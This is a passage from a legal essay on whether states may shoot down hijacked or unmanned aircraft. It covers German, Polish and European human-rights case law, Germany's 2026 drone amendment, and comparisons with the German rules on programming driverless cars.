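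Britain has no statute on renegade aircraft. The nearest written authority is section 3 of the Criminal Law Act 1967, which allows anyone to use reasonable force to prevent crime but was not written with bystanders in mind. A minister charged with murdering passengers would also have to deal with Dudley and Stephens, which rejected necessity as a defence to murder, and the narrow exception made in the conjoined twins case. The French prime minister has clearer authority over air defence, but a rule about who decides does not settle whether the passengers may be killed.

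Under an agreement signed in 2015, Belgian and Dutch fighters take turns guarding the airspace of Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg against renegade aircraft. The Dutch justice minister decides whether to fire over the Netherlands, and the Belgian defence minister decides over Belgium. Luxembourg, which has no fighters of its own, accepted interception but not lethal force. An airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour can cross Luxembourg in about six minutes. A Dutch pilot following it there from Belgium could no longer be ordered to fire after crossing the border.

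### What "absolutely necessary" force allows

All of these European states are parties to the European Convention on Human Rights except Russia, which ceased to be one in September 2022. Article 2 of the Convention protects the right to life, but permits force that is "no more than absolutely necessary" for certain purposes, including defending any person from unlawful violence. The article does not expressly require that the person killed be the attacker, which gives supporters of shooting down the aircraft their best textual argument.

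In 2008, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal noted that the European Court of Human Rights had never ruled on a case that set one life against another. It relied instead on that court's strict approach in other cases, such as McCann v United Kingdom (1995). British soldiers in Gibraltar had shot dead three IRA members whom they suspected of planning to set off a bomb, but who were carrying neither weapons nor a detonator. The European Court found a violation of Article 2, mainly because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. It also explained that the exceptions in Article 2 primarily describe when states may use force that could kill unintentionally, rather than when they may kill intentionally.

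Two later Russian cases more closely resemble the hijacked aircraft scenario. In October 2002, Chechen gunmen took more than 900 people hostage in a Moscow theatre and placed explosives among them. After three days, security forces pumped a narcotic gas through the ventilation system and stormed the building. About 130 hostages died, most of them from the effects of the gas.

In Finogenov v Russia (2011), the court accepted the decision to use the gas because the hostages faced a real and serious danger of mass death, and the gas, though potentially lethal, left them a high chance of survival. The court was also willing to relax the test of absolute necessity where the authorities had to act under great time pressure and with little control over events. It was stricter about the evacuation, which the authorities had more time to plan. Rescuers had too little medical help and too little information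 about the gas, so the court found that Russia had violated Article 2.

Around 86% of the hostages in the theatre survived, whereas shooting down the aircraft in the standard case would kill all the passengers. The gas was also part of an attempt to save the people it endangered, while the missile can save only other people. Finogenov therefore supports a minister who has to decide quickly on poor information, but it gives little support for killing the passengers.

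Tagayeva v Russia (2017) is more of an obstacle. In September 2004, terrorists held more than 1,100 people, many of them children, in a school in Beslan. The siege ended on the third day with explosions, a fire and an assault, and more than 330 people died. The court accepted that the situation justified lethal force. But Russian forces had fired tank guns, grenade launchers and thermobaric weapons at the building while hostages and terrorists were mixed together inside. The judges held that such indiscriminate force could not be absolutely necessary. A missile fired at an airliner would also kill hostages along with hijackers.

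The comparison is inexact because the soldiers at Beslan were supposed to rescue the hostages and could have used more precise weapons. A fighter pilot facing a doomed airliner has no weapon that would spare the passengers, and holding fire would not save them. If the attack was certain, the court might regard the missile as the only means of protecting 1,000 people and the passengers' deaths as unintended. It could also decide, as the German and Polish judges did, that no aim makes it necessary to kill people who threaten nobody. Neither case settles the question, but a government would be unwise to treat them as permission to shoot down the aircraft.

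The European Court of Human Rights also expects states to have clear rules on lethal force, and faulted Russia in Tagayeva for not having them. That requirement is hard to reconcile with leaving everything to a minister's judgement, or with the advice to rely on necessity after the event. In Germany and Poland, a clear rule can forbid shooting down an aircraft or allow it only when everyone aboard is an attacker, but it cannot authorise killing the passengers.

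People on the ground also have rights under Article 2. In Osman v United Kingdom (1998), the court held that authorities who know of a real and immediate risk to someone's life must take reasonable measures within their powers to prevent it. In Tagayeva it found that Russia had failed to act on warnings of an attack in the area. But a measure that a country's constitution forbids may fall outside those powers. The family of someone killed in the building would have a much better case if officials had failed to evacuate it than if they had only refused to shoot down the plane.

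### When a hijacking could be an act of war

Poland's defence minister tried to defend Article 122a by describing terrorism as a war crime committed in peacetime. He thought this justified applying the procedure for foreign military aircraft to civil ones. His argument has some basis in the Convention, which lets governments suspend the right to life in an emergency only for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

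War raises two legal questions that are easy to confuse. The first is when a state may use force against another. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows it to do so in self-defence if it suffers an armed attack. In Nicaragua v United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that an armed attack can include a state's sending armed bands across a border, if the scale and effects of their actions are comparable to those of an attack by regular forces. A hijacking that a foreign government ordered, and that could kill thousands, might well meet this test, but a disturbed man's flight in a stolen motor glider would not.

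Lawyers disagree about how the law treats attacks by groups acting without a state. After 11 September 2001, the UN Security Council recognised the right of self-defence in a resolution about the attacks. NATO invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time, provisionally on 12 September, and confirmed this on 2 October, once the United States had shown that the attack came from abroad. The fighter pilots over Washington would have had to act before knowing whether a hijacked aircraft was part of a war.

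Even if a hijacking counts as an armed attack, that doesn't determine what a state may do to its own passengers. A state can invoke self-defence under the UN Charter against a complaint from another state, such as the one where the airliner is registered. The law of armed conflict, which governs whom soldiers may attack, applies only if there is an armed conflict. Fighting between states qualifies, but fighting between a state and an armed group qualifies only if it reaches a certain intensity and the group is organised. A single hijacking would rarely meet these conditions.

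If that law does apply, a commander would have to work through roughly four steps:

1. Civil airliners are normally protected, but one that an enemy is using as a weapon can become a military objective.
2. The passengers and crew remain civilians, and nobody may make them the target.
3. The commander must take all feasible precautions, such as trying to divert the aircraft or waiting until it is over open country.
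4. The expected civilian deaths must not be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

In the standard case the shot would probably pass. The fourth step weighs the deaths of the 150 passengers against a military advantage, rather than directly against the lives of 1,000 people in a building. Stopping an enemy weapon on its way to its target is such an advantage, and although the law sets no ratio, most commanders would regard 150 deaths as proportionate to it.

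Germany has already judged one bombing by these standards. In September 2009, near Kunduz in Afghanistan, a German colonel called in an air strike on two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. Dozens of people died, many of them civilians. Federal prosecutors treated the fighting as an armed conflict and closed their investigation in 2010, accepting that the colonel had believed only insurgents were near the tankers. Although the case doesn't show that he could lawfully have killed 150 hostages knowingly, it shows that German officials can judge a deliberate strike by the laws of war, under which its legality depends on whether civilian deaths were foreseeable and excessive.

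The usual reason for this looser standard is that if every foreseeable civilian death made an attack unlawful, an army could protect its guns by placing them among civilians, and a state could hardly defend itself. Soldiers on both sides accept rules that limit killing only because those rules still allow them to fight. Neither hijackers nor their passengers are party to such an agreement.

### "Quasi-defence" and the duty to sacrifice oneself

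In early 2007 Wolfgang Schäuble proposed a "quasi state of defence" to bring the shooting down of a hijacked aircraft under these rules. He wanted to amend the Basic Law so that the armed forces could act in defence and also against other attacks on "the foundations of the community". A formal state of defence normally needs a two-thirds majority in the Bundestag and the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder, although it counts as declared if an armed attack leaves parliament unable to act. Schäuble's proposal would have let the government act as if at war without either approval.

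The amendment could have solved the problem of military weapons, but not the problem of dignity, because a new label in a clause about the armed forces cannot change what dignity requires.

The constitutional lawyer Otto Depenheuer offered the missing argument in his 2007 book *Selbstbehauptung des Rechtsstaates*. He held that a state under the rule of law must be able to assert itself against enemies who reject it, and that citizens may owe it their lives in an extreme emergency. On this view, the passengers die as members of a political community, and the community should honour their sacrifice. The state would not be treating them as objects, because it would be holding them to a duty they have as citizens.

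The Federal Constitutional Court left room for such a duty only if an attack aims to destroy the state, and it thought these hijackings did not. Depenheuer would reply that terrorists reject the whole political order, whatever building they hit. But if hostility to the state is enough, the exception covers nearly every political hijacking, including those the court excluded. The German state would have survived the loss of a tower with 1,000 people in it, as the American state survived the worse attacks of September 11.

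His account also applies the word "sacrifice" too broadly. People can choose to give their lives for others, and some of those aboard United 93 may have done so. Passengers who don't know about the minister's order haven't made that choice, and a child on board has no civic duty to perform. The minister makes the decision for them, even if they are honoured afterwards.

The main objection to classifying a hijacking as war is that the ruling's ban would then protect passengers only when the government chose not to classify it that way. The hijackers would also gain the status of wartime enemies, which many of them want.

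Poland's constitution blocks this route more firmly. The Trybunał Konstytucyjny pointed out that a terrorist attack does not create a state of emergency until the authorities formally declare one. Even under martial law, no statute may restrict human dignity or the legal protection of life. The judges therefore rejected theories that would justify suspending or modifying civil rights during a "war on terror".

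The objection does not resolve the case of a real war. Suppose an enemy army is already bombing German cities and its commandos seize an airliner to hit a command post. This would be a war, and the law of armed conflict might well permit shooting the airliner down. The passengers would be as helpless and innocent as those of a peacetime hijacking. If the object formula forbids killing passengers in peacetime, the enemy's orders to the hijackers seem a poor reason to allow it in war. Defenders of the ruling can say that a state fighting for its existence may have claims on people that it lacks in peacetime, but this concedes part of Depenheuer's argument. Otherwise they have to accept that the ban also applies in war, and explain how a country could defend itself against an enemy who takes hostages.

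## Aircraft with nobody on board

Since March 2026, the German armed forces have had the power to shoot down an unmanned aircraft to prevent a disaster. For the 20 years before that, the Aviation Security Act did not allow them to shoot down anything. The 2006 judgment had struck out all of § 14(3), which covered both occupied and unmanned aircraft, although the judges saw no violation of dignity in shooting down an aircraft with nobody aboard. Two later rulings and a new statute have restored the power to shoot down unmanned aircraft but have not changed the ban on killing innocent occupants.

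### How military weapons became lawful

The Federal Constitutional Court has two panels, called Senates, and the First Senate gave the 2006 judgment. Bavaria and Hesse had a separate case against the act before the Second Senate, whose judges doubted the First Senate's view that soldiers helping the police may use only police weapons. A Senate that wants to depart from the other's view must put the question to a plenary of both. The plenary, made up of 15 judges, answered it on 3 July 2012.

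The Federal Constitutional Court (2012) lifted the ban on military weapons, with one dissent. The First Senate had reasoned that Article 35 of the Basic Law only lets the armed forces "support" the police. The plenary pointed out that another article uses the same word for soldiers fighting armed insurgents, and lawyers accept that those soldiers may use military weapons. It added that Article 35 is meant to counter dangers effectively. The drafters of 1968 had floods in mind but left no clear record of which weapons they meant to allow.

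The plenary attached strict conditions:

- The event must be catastrophic in scale. It is not enough that a Land's police cannot cope.
- The disaster must already be under way, so that catastrophic harm will in all probability follow soon.
- Soldiers and their weapons must be the last resort. This applies both to sending them at all and to what they use.

The judges kept the 2006 rule that when a danger threatens more than one Land, the whole cabinet must decide. The cabinet cannot delegate this decision to a single minister, and parliament cannot do so by statute, even when time is short. The judges also ruled out using unwritten emergency powers to bypass the cabinet. A minister who shared Franz Josef Jung's view could therefore not claim such powers to deploy the fighters, regardless of how a criminal court later judged the shooting.

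Reinhard Gaier, the dissenting judge, objected that the court had in effect amended the constitution. The government had tried to add military weapons to Article 35 by a proper amendment but had not won the necessary majority. He also thought the two halves of the ruling were inconsistent. A danger that calls for a missile usually leaves only minutes to respond, and a cabinet is slow, so he reasoned that drafters who gave the decision to the cabinet cannot have had missiles in mind.

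Gaier's argument about the drafters is open to dispute, but he was right about the practical problem. An airliner flying at 800 kilometres an hour covers more than 130 kilometres during a ten-minute conference call. The plenary made the weapons lawful but kept a procedure that will often be too slow for anyone to use them.

The plenary did not reconsider human dignity. The judges noted that the 2006 judgment also rested on dignity, but the Second Senate had not asked about it.

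On 20 March 2013 the Second Senate applied the plenary's answers. It struck out the two sentences that let the defence minister decide alone in urgent cases affecting several Länder, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Application for judicial review submitted by Bavaria and Hesse* (2013). It upheld the rest of what it reviewed, including the power to force aircraft to land and to fire warning shots.

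The Second Senate upheld § 15, which lets fighters check, warn or divert an aircraft at the request of air traffic control, but only on a particular reading. If the crew might be lost or ill, the fighters are providing technical help, which requires no formal decision to deploy the armed forces. Once officials have determined that someone means to use the aircraft as a weapon, the fighters are there to threaten, and the government must first make that formal decision.

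After these rulings, the constitution no longer barred shooting down an empty aircraft in an extreme emergency. But the plenary had also held that the armed forces need a federal statute before they may use military weapons against an attacking aircraft, and parliament did not pass one for more than 13 years.

### The amendment of 2026

Drones eventually changed this. The German government told parliament in December 2025 that reports of illegal drones over critical infrastructure had risen sharply since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that foreign states might be responsible for some of the flights. The armed forces could already shoot down a foreign power's military drones as a matter of defence, and they could protect their own bases. The bill covered the remaining cases, in which they help the police.

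The Bundestag passed the bill unchanged on 26 February 2026. On 6 March, the Bundesrat, which represents the Länder, decided not to send it to mediation, according to its *Zweites Gesetz zur Änderung des Luftsicherheitsgesetzes* (2026). The act is dated 11 March and took effect the day after its publication in the Federal Law Gazette. The Bundesministerium des Innern's *Verordnung zum Nationalen Luftsicherheitsprogramm (NLspV)* (2026), a draft regulation from August, still cites it as the latest amendment to the Aviation Security Act.

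The new § 15a(2) allows the armed forces to use weapons "or other means", such as jammers, against unmanned aircraft to prevent an especially grave accident. The government's examples include attacks on crowds at large events or on liquefied gas terminals, and drones that spread chemical or radioactive material.

The amendment does not address aircraft that carry only attackers, but parliament could permit shooting one down now that the plenary has lifted the bar on using military weapons.

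| Who is on board | Could parliament permit a shot to prevent a catastrophe? | Does the act permit one? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Yes | Yes, since March 2026 |
| Only attackers | Yes, if it is proportionate | No |
| Innocent occupants | No | No |

If another man circled over Frankfurt alone in a stolen motor glider, the German act would still allow nothing beyond warning shots. Anyone who shot him down would have to rely on the general law of self-defence. It is strange that Germany, unlike Poland, has no statute for this case, since the Frankfurt incident led to the act.

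Experts disagreed about the bill at a hearing of the interior committee on 26 January, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 22. Sitzung* (2026). Arnd Krummen of the police union GdP argued that stopping drones is police work, and that the bill would in practice lower the deliberately high threshold for using soldiers at home. He thought technical help from the armed forces was enough. Heiko Stotz of the German Armed Forces Association welcomed the new powers, but warned that neither the armed forces nor the police had enough equipment to counter drones across the country.

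Simon Gauseweg, a lawyer at the European University Viadrina, supported the power in principle but doubted it would matter much. He read the court's case law as requiring a disaster on the scale of a civil war or a military attack, such as a drone attack on a nuclear power station or a dam. He said the new role for the armed forces would be "symbolic politics" if the government respected that limit, and would blur the line between police and military tasks if it did not.

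The Greens and the Left voted against the bill in committee. According to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026), the Greens complained that it changed almost nothing and let the federation and the Länder go on blaming each other. The Left thought it clearly exceeded the constitution's limits, and pointed out that shooting down a drone full of chemical or radioactive material is a poor way to protect the people underneath. That is a good objection to some shots, but it does not apply to a drone carrying explosives towards a dam.

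### Who may give the order

Under the old § 13(2), if a danger threatened a single Land, the defence minister personally decided whether to deploy the armed forces, after consulting the interior minister. The amended version gives the decision to "the Federal Ministry of Defence", which only has to inform the interior ministry without delay. This wording lets the minister delegate. The government explained that the ministry will decide along the military chain of command and that the head of the air force, for example, could be given powers over individual measures, but it didn't set a lowest rank for delegation. § 15a(2) doesn't name anyone who has to approve the shot, whereas the old § 14(4) required an order from the minister.

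Jan Köstering, a member of parliament for the Left, asked at the hearing whether this removed an important safeguard. Gauseweg thought the loss was small because the defence minister still commands the armed forces, answers for what they do, and can reserve the decision or step in at any time. Junior staff would therefore not be deciding alone. The defence ministry gains a chain of command that works around the clock without anyone having to wake the minister. Gauseweg was more troubled that the interior ministry no longer has a say, because this moves the armed forces closer to being an auxiliary police force.

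His defence of delegation is convincing for drones. If an officer wrongly shoots down an empty aircraft over open ground, the state has to replace it for the owner. The 2005 act reserved the order to a minister because the aircraft might have had people on board.

The amended § 13(2) covers occupied airliners as well as drones. If an airliner threatens one Land, an officer with delegated authority can deploy fighters to force it off course or fire warning shots, but has no power to order it shot down.

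The decision to deploy the armed forces also cannot be delegated when the danger affects more than one Land. The large chemical works at Ludwigshafen are in Rhineland-Palatinate, and Mannheim, across the Rhine, is in Baden-Württemberg. If a drone attack on the works could send a toxic cloud over both cities, only the whole cabinet could deploy the armed forces. Parliament could not have changed this without amending the constitution. The worst attacks are the most likely to affect several Länder, so the quicker procedure is least likely to be available for them.

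### Two safeguards missing from the text

§ 15a(2) leaves out both conditions of the old § 14(3), a compelling assumption of an attack and the lack of any other means. The Bundesregierung put similar conditions in the explanatory memorandum, where it wrote that soldiers may use force if they have to assume an attack on people or on a critical installation and force is "the only means". Courts can use the memorandum to interpret the statute, but it is not law. Legislators can write such a condition into the provision itself, as Bavaria's did in its police law. Under Gesetze Bayern's *Art. 29a Einsatz technischer Mittel gegen unbemannte Luftfahrtsysteme oder Fahrzeugsysteme*, the police may use force against a drone only if other ways of averting the danger would be hopeless or much more difficult.

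The omission probably does not make the power unconstitutional. In 2013 the judges held that §§ 13 and 14 incorporate all the limits of Article 35 because they use its term, "especially grave accident". Section 15a(2) uses the same term, so a court would very likely read the plenary's last-resort rule into it. Section 14(2), which also applies, requires soldiers to choose the measure likely to do the least harm. But a soldier on duty would find the last-resort rule more easily in the statute than in a 2012 ruling.

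The memorandum may also mislead soldiers about the threshold. It refers to critical installations in general, such as energy and transport facilities, while Gauseweg insisted that most critical infrastructure would not qualify. An officer who followed only the memorandum might fire at a drone over a substation even though the constitution leaves the matter to the police.

The second safeguard is the duty in § 15(1) to check an aircraft and try to warn and divert it before doing anything more forceful. The government said this duty doesn't apply to § 15a(2), because § 15(1) refers only to the measures in § 14(1). This is sensible for a small drone, because nobody is aboard to see a fighter jet signal by rocking its wings, and the drone may reach its target within seconds.

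But a check can also establish whether anyone is on board. In July 1989 a Soviet pilot ejected from his MiG-23 over Poland, and the aircraft flew on without him. American fighter pilots flew alongside it and saw that the cockpit was empty. It crashed into a house in Belgium and killed an 18-year-old. With a large aircraft, a check of this kind by a pilot or a sensor may be the only way to tell whether a shot would kill anyone on board. If there is any sign of people aboard, § 14(2) arguably still requires such a check, because choosing the least harmful measure requires knowing whom it would harm.

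### What "unmanned" means

The power in § 15a(2) depends on the word *unbemannt* ("unmanned"), which the Aviation Security Act does not define. The Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Luftverkehrsgesetz*, the general air traffic act, counts unmanned flying devices as aircraft, but its list does not settle whether such devices may have passengers.

EU law is clearer that an aircraft can carry passengers and still be unmanned. Regulation 2018/1139, the EU's basic law on civil aviation, defines an unmanned aircraft as one that flies, or is designed to fly, autonomously or by remote control "without a pilot on board". The definition doesn't mention passengers. A later regulation, 2019/947, confirms that they make no difference by placing unmanned flights that carry people in its most strictly regulated category. The German version uses the same term as § 15a, as the title of the Bundesregierung's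 *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Anpassung nationaler Regelungen an die Durchführungsverordnung (EU) 2019/947* (2021) shows.

In 2023 the Chinese aviation authority certified the EHang 216-S, an electric air taxi with two passenger seats and no pilot. Suppose someone hacks into the control link of such a taxi while it is carrying a couple over a German city and steers it towards a packed stadium. The taxi is unmanned under the EU definition, so soldiers could shoot it down if § 15a(2) used the word in the same sense.

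That reading would bring back most of what the judges struck down in 2006, with weaker safeguards. An officer could give the order instead of the minister, and nobody would have to inspect the taxi first. The couple would be even more helpless than airline passengers, since they would have no cockpit to storm and perhaps no controls to seize. Oddly, the definition would still protect the passengers of an aircraft like the Helios airliner of 2005, which flew on autopilot with its crew unconscious. It would count as manned because it had pilots on board, even though they were no more able to fly it than the couple would be to fly the taxi.

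The 2006 judgment rules this reading out. The judges objected to § 14(3) because the state would kill innocent people who could not escape, in order to save others, and this objection applies whether or not one of those people is a pilot. The judges contrasted "unmanned" aircraft with aircraft that have people inside, and approved of force against unmanned ones because nobody's life was at stake.

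If a statutory provision can bear two meanings and only one is compatible with the constitution, German courts adopt that one. The Federal Constitutional Court did so with § 15 in 2013. A court could likewise read "unmanned aircraft" in § 15a(2) as an aircraft with no one aboard.

Judges may not use this method to contradict a statute's clear wording or purpose. That would have been a problem with § 14(3), whose official explanation referred to the people on board. It is much less of a problem here, because nothing suggests that parliament was thinking of passengers when it voted. The government's memorandum equates unmanned aircraft with drones. It describes them as weapons in themselves or as a way of delivering explosives and dangerous substances, and none of its examples mentions people on board. Thiel and Probst (2025), in *Zwischen Luftverkehr und Gefahrenabwehr*, likewise treat "drones"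 as the everyday word for unmanned aircraft systems.

The best argument for the wider reading is consistency, since a word in a German aviation statute would normally mean what it means in EU aviation law. But the EU regulation's definitions apply only for its own purposes, which are mainly to decide what needs a certificate and who needs a licence. Whether a pilot is on board is a sensible test for those purposes, but a law on when soldiers may destroy an aircraft has to depend on whether anyone is on board.

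The narrower reading defines what the power covers, but a soldier still has to determine whether a particular aircraft is empty. Gerald Wissel, who spoke for the commercial drone industry at the hearing, expects about 10,000 commercial drone flights a day in Germany within ten years. He said that observers on the ground cannot tell a toy from a medical delivery or a hostile drone, and called for a live picture of the lower airspace that would show each aircraft's operator and purpose. Such a picture could also show which flights are carrying passengers, unless someone has tampered with the signal.

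Parliament could clarify the meaning of "unmanned" by adding "with no person on board" to § 15a(2). Until it does, whether people in a pilotless air taxi are protected depends on whether the officer with delegated authority knows that "unmanned" has a narrower meaning in this act than in the EU's aviation rules.

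## Settling the choice in advance by program

Suppose the German air force programmed its air defence system to fire on a civil aircraft whenever the probability of an attack exceeds 95%, no other way of stopping it remains, and the people at risk on the ground outnumber those on board by at least five to one. In the standard case the system would fire. This program is an advance rule, meaning a general instruction, whether in a statute, an order or a program, that settles before the event when the state will use force.

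There is a short argument that Germany could not adopt it:

1. Under the 2006 judgment, parliament may not give a general authorisation to kill innocent occupants.
2. A state's program for firing on such aircraft is a general authorisation.
3. The constitution therefore forbids the program too.

The judges ruled only on the statute, not on a pilot who fires anyway, so the argument depends on whether a program is more like the statute or more like the pilot's decision.

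### Whether a program is an authorisation

The hypothetical program is like the statute in most ways. A pilot decides once, about one aircraft, but programmers write the program while nobody is in danger, and it applies to every aircraft that meets its conditions, including some they never imagined. It can also go further than § 14(3), which let the minister refuse to give the order, because it fires without anyone's approval.

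If a statute makes a killing lawful, the passengers have to tolerate it, but a program has no legal force and cannot impose that duty. A defender of the program could say that the ministry is only preparing for an emergency, much like a pilot who privately resolves to fire.

This defence fails in Germany because the armed forces need a statute before they may fire on an attacking aircraft. The ministry would have to name a statute that covers its program, and that statute would have to permit what § 14(3) permitted. Without such a statute, the program is a standing plan to break the law. The program is not itself an authorisation, so the second premise is slightly wrong, but the conclusion still follows because the program needs an authorisation that parliament cannot give.

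In *Der Weichensteller 4.0*, an article on the criminal liability of programmers, Wörner argues similarly about driverless cars. Programmers have to apply the law like anyone else. A permission to sacrifice a few people for many would have to come from parliament, which tried to grant one in § 14(3) and failed.

### Choices that people make beforehand

Another defence is that the machine only carries out what people have decided. Van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, give the example of a guided torpedo, which makes no moral decision when it hits its target because people made that decision when they launched it. They find it harder to classify a naval mine that explodes when it recognises a ship's acoustic signature, or an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat. In their view,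 whether such a machine makes a moral decision depends on how much freedom it has in interpreting its instructions.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes "advance control directives" for autonomous weapons, modelled on the advance care directives in which patients record what treatment they want if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first get to know a weapon in trials and in simulations run at a speed people can follow. They would then record what it may do and accept responsibility for it.

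Directives of this kind are a good answer to the worry that nobody is responsible for what a machine does. They don't help against the 2006 judgment, which also concerned a choice that people had made in advance. If the programmers have settled everything, they have decided in general terms that innocent occupants may die, as parliament did. If they have left the machine some discretion, no person has decided about this particular aircraft, and the comparison with a pilot fails. The medical model doesn't fit either, because patients sign for themselves, whereas a commander would sign for the passengers.

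Deciding early also has a practical drawback. Van Diggelen and colleagues point out that it gives people more time to think but less accurate information. They suggest settling as much as possible beforehand and letting people make last-minute adjustments. Few programmers would have foreseen a case like the Helios airliner, in which a man ignored the fighters while probably trying to save the plane.

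A better defence is to limit the program to lawful cases. It could fire only on aircraft with nobody on board or, if parliament passed the necessary statute, on aircraft carrying only attackers. The judges saw no violation of dignity in either case, so the argument from dignity no longer applies. Such a system might still mistake an occupied aircraft for an empty one, but the fact that people or machines sometimes misapply a power does not make it a power to kill the innocent. This defence doesn't work for the invented program, because the purpose of its ratio is to weigh the people on board against those on the ground.

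German criminal lawyers have doubted that a program could recognise the lawful cases. Mitsch (2018), in *Die Probleme der Kollisionsfälle beim autonomen Fahren*, asks how a car is supposed to distinguish a robber pointing a pistol from a police officer making an arrest. He quotes Volker Erb, who in 2017 called it completely utopian to expect computers to make such legal assessments. That view now looks too pessimistic, since AI models can describe such a scene and argue the law on both sides. But a camera cannot show some of the decisive facts, such as whether the man at the controls of a descending airliner wants to crash it or land it.

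### The Ethics Commission on driverless cars

German law has had to deal with rules set in advance for driverless cars. Such a car may be unable to stop in time and have people in every direction it could take, and its manufacturer has to decide beforehand what it will do. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) drew up 20 rules for these cars. The federal transport minister had appointed the commission, and Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired it.

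Rule 8 states that programmers cannot standardise a genuine choice between one life and another, because such a choice depends on the particular situation. Rule 9 forbids selecting victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, and offsetting victims against one another. It accepts that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". Under the same rule, those who create a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who have no part in it.

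The Ethics Commission had trouble explaining how these statements fit together. It thought legislators should observe the 2006 judgment, although lawyers and philosophers dispute it. But it distinguished the aircraft from a car program whose victims nobody can yet identify. If such a program lowered every road user's risk equally, minimising deaths might be compatible with dignity, because it was "in the interests of those sacrificed before they were identifiable as such". The members compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. Yet they refused to conclude that a car may kill one person to save several, and they classed every killing by an autonomous vehicle as a wrong.

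They tried to spare manufacturers the consequences with a comparison to airbags. If an airbag inflates improperly and kills someone, the death is a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything one could reasonably expect. The comparison works for malfunctions but is much less convincing for a car that kills a pedestrian because it was programmed to swerve.

The Commission's members could not agree on what a car should do when people are already in immediate danger together and it can only affect how many of them die. Requiring the course that kills the fewest people seemed reasonable to them, but they asked for further study. This is the closest they came to the standard aircraft case, where the judges had already answered the question.

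In the Technical University of Munich interview *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, one member, the business ethicist Christoph Lütge, explained how car programs differ from the aircraft case. He said a hijacked plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas a car program reduces casualties without anyone knowing who the victims will be. But he is comparing a general rule for cars with an order about a single aircraft. When Parliament passed § 14(3), it did not know who the victims would be either, and the judges still struck the provision down.

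The Ethics Commission also worried about self-determination. Its example was a driver on a hillside road who can either go over the cliff or risk hitting children. In a driverless car, someone else has already made this choice for the occupants, even if it is the right one. The objection has less force for airline passengers, because other people make the decision for them whether it is left to a minister or programmed in advance.

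### The driving law of 2021 and what followed

Parliament adopted only some of these rules. The Autonomous Driving Act of July 2021 requires every car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three requirements:

- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it must take account of their importance and give human life the highest priority.
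- If harm to human life is unavoidable whatever the car does, it may not weigh people by personal characteristics.

A car must therefore hit a parked van rather than a cyclist, and may not choose between two cyclists by their age. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, points out that the act does not address how many people would be harmed. Parliament left out the ban on offsetting victims against one another but did not require cars to spare the larger group.

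A government decree of 2022 added that a car may not prioritise protecting its occupants over protecting other people. According to Kirchmair, this was a response to a Mercedes representative who had said the company's cars would put their occupants first. In August 2022 the European Commission adopted similar rules for approving fully automated vehicles. These rules also require the car to "minimise risks" to its occupants and other road users. This could mean the car must steer towards the smaller group, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

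Kirchmair wants legislators to decide the question, because otherwise manufacturers will. He thinks the state's duty to protect life may well favour saving the larger group, and notes that most survey respondents prefer this. For now, a manufacturer that programs a car to kill one person instead of five breaks no express rule in the driving act, but its programmers could face prosecution for manslaughter.

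### Where cars and aircraft differ

On the road, the danger comes from the car, which kills the people ahead if it drives on and someone else if it swerves, so its maker has a part in the deaths either way. According to Wörner, *Notstandsrecht für selbstfahrende Autos?* (Weigend 2017) argues from this that the programmer has a duty not to kill either group, cannot keep both duties, and may therefore let a random generator choose. Wörner answers that the programmer can keep both by writing no command that kills anyone, since only saving the people ahead requires an active command to swerve. Even without this objection, Weigend's argument doesn't work for a hijacked aircraft, because the hijackers created the danger to the building and the state kills nobody if it holds fire.

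Those who defend programs that minimise deaths mostly appeal to everyone's prospects before an emergency. Schuster (2016) argues in the lecture slides *Das Dilemma-Problem aus Sicht* that, when the programmer writes the code, every member of society is better off if cars spare the larger group.

But this is not true of a night worker who always walks home alone. This person is never part of a crowd, so the rule only adds to their risk. *Selbstfahrende Autos und Trolley-Probleme* (2016) lists higher risks for particular groups and bad incentives among the problems with programs that weigh victims against one another. For example, a car that minimises injuries would sooner hit a cyclist with a helmet than one without, which penalises the cyclist for wearing it.

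A program for hijacked aircraft might do better on this test if the passengers are doomed anyway, whereas the pedestrian on the pavement would have lived. The judges still ruled against the statute, so a gain for everyone beforehand cannot be enough for them.

The most important constitutional difference is who does the killing. A private company builds the car and a private person uses it, while the state licenses it and sets limits. An air defence system belongs to the armed forces, so its shots are the state's own acts. Kirchmair accepts that if the law required cars to hit the smaller group, the state would be responsible for those deaths. The German act contains no rule about numbers, so it does not impose that requirement.

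Cars also rarely face a choice between certain deaths. Kirchmair argues that their programs mostly compare probabilities of collision and injury, and that the hijacked aircraft is a misleading model for them. A pedestrian hit by a braking car at 30 kilometres an hour will probably survive, but the passengers of an airliner hit by a missile almost certainly will not. A lawyer could therefore, without contradiction, accept a car program that lowers expected casualties and reject the hypothetical air defence program.

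### Whether an excuse can cover a programmer

Most German scholars would let a pilot who fired in the standard case go unpunished, under an unwritten excuse for extreme conflicts of duty. A ministry might hope that this excuse would also cover the people who write and approve its program.

According to the Ethics Commission, a driver acts unlawfully by killing one person to save several, but is not necessarily to blame. A court judges blame afterwards, in light of the particular circumstances, and the Commission thought that programmers could not readily turn that judgement into a general rule beforehand.

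Wörner imagines five teenagers running in front of a driverless car that can avoid them only by swerving into a mother and child. A human driver who swerved might have an excuse, but the programmer has none, because the excuse is for someone who acts in the emergency itself and under its extreme pressure. She concludes that the car must not swerve even if all five die, and admits that this is unsatisfying.

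Mitsch makes the related point that necessity requires a present danger, and none exists while the programmer is at work. A driver reacts to a danger he perceives, whereas a programmer works only from imagined scenarios. The programmer even creates the danger to the people the car will later swerve towards.

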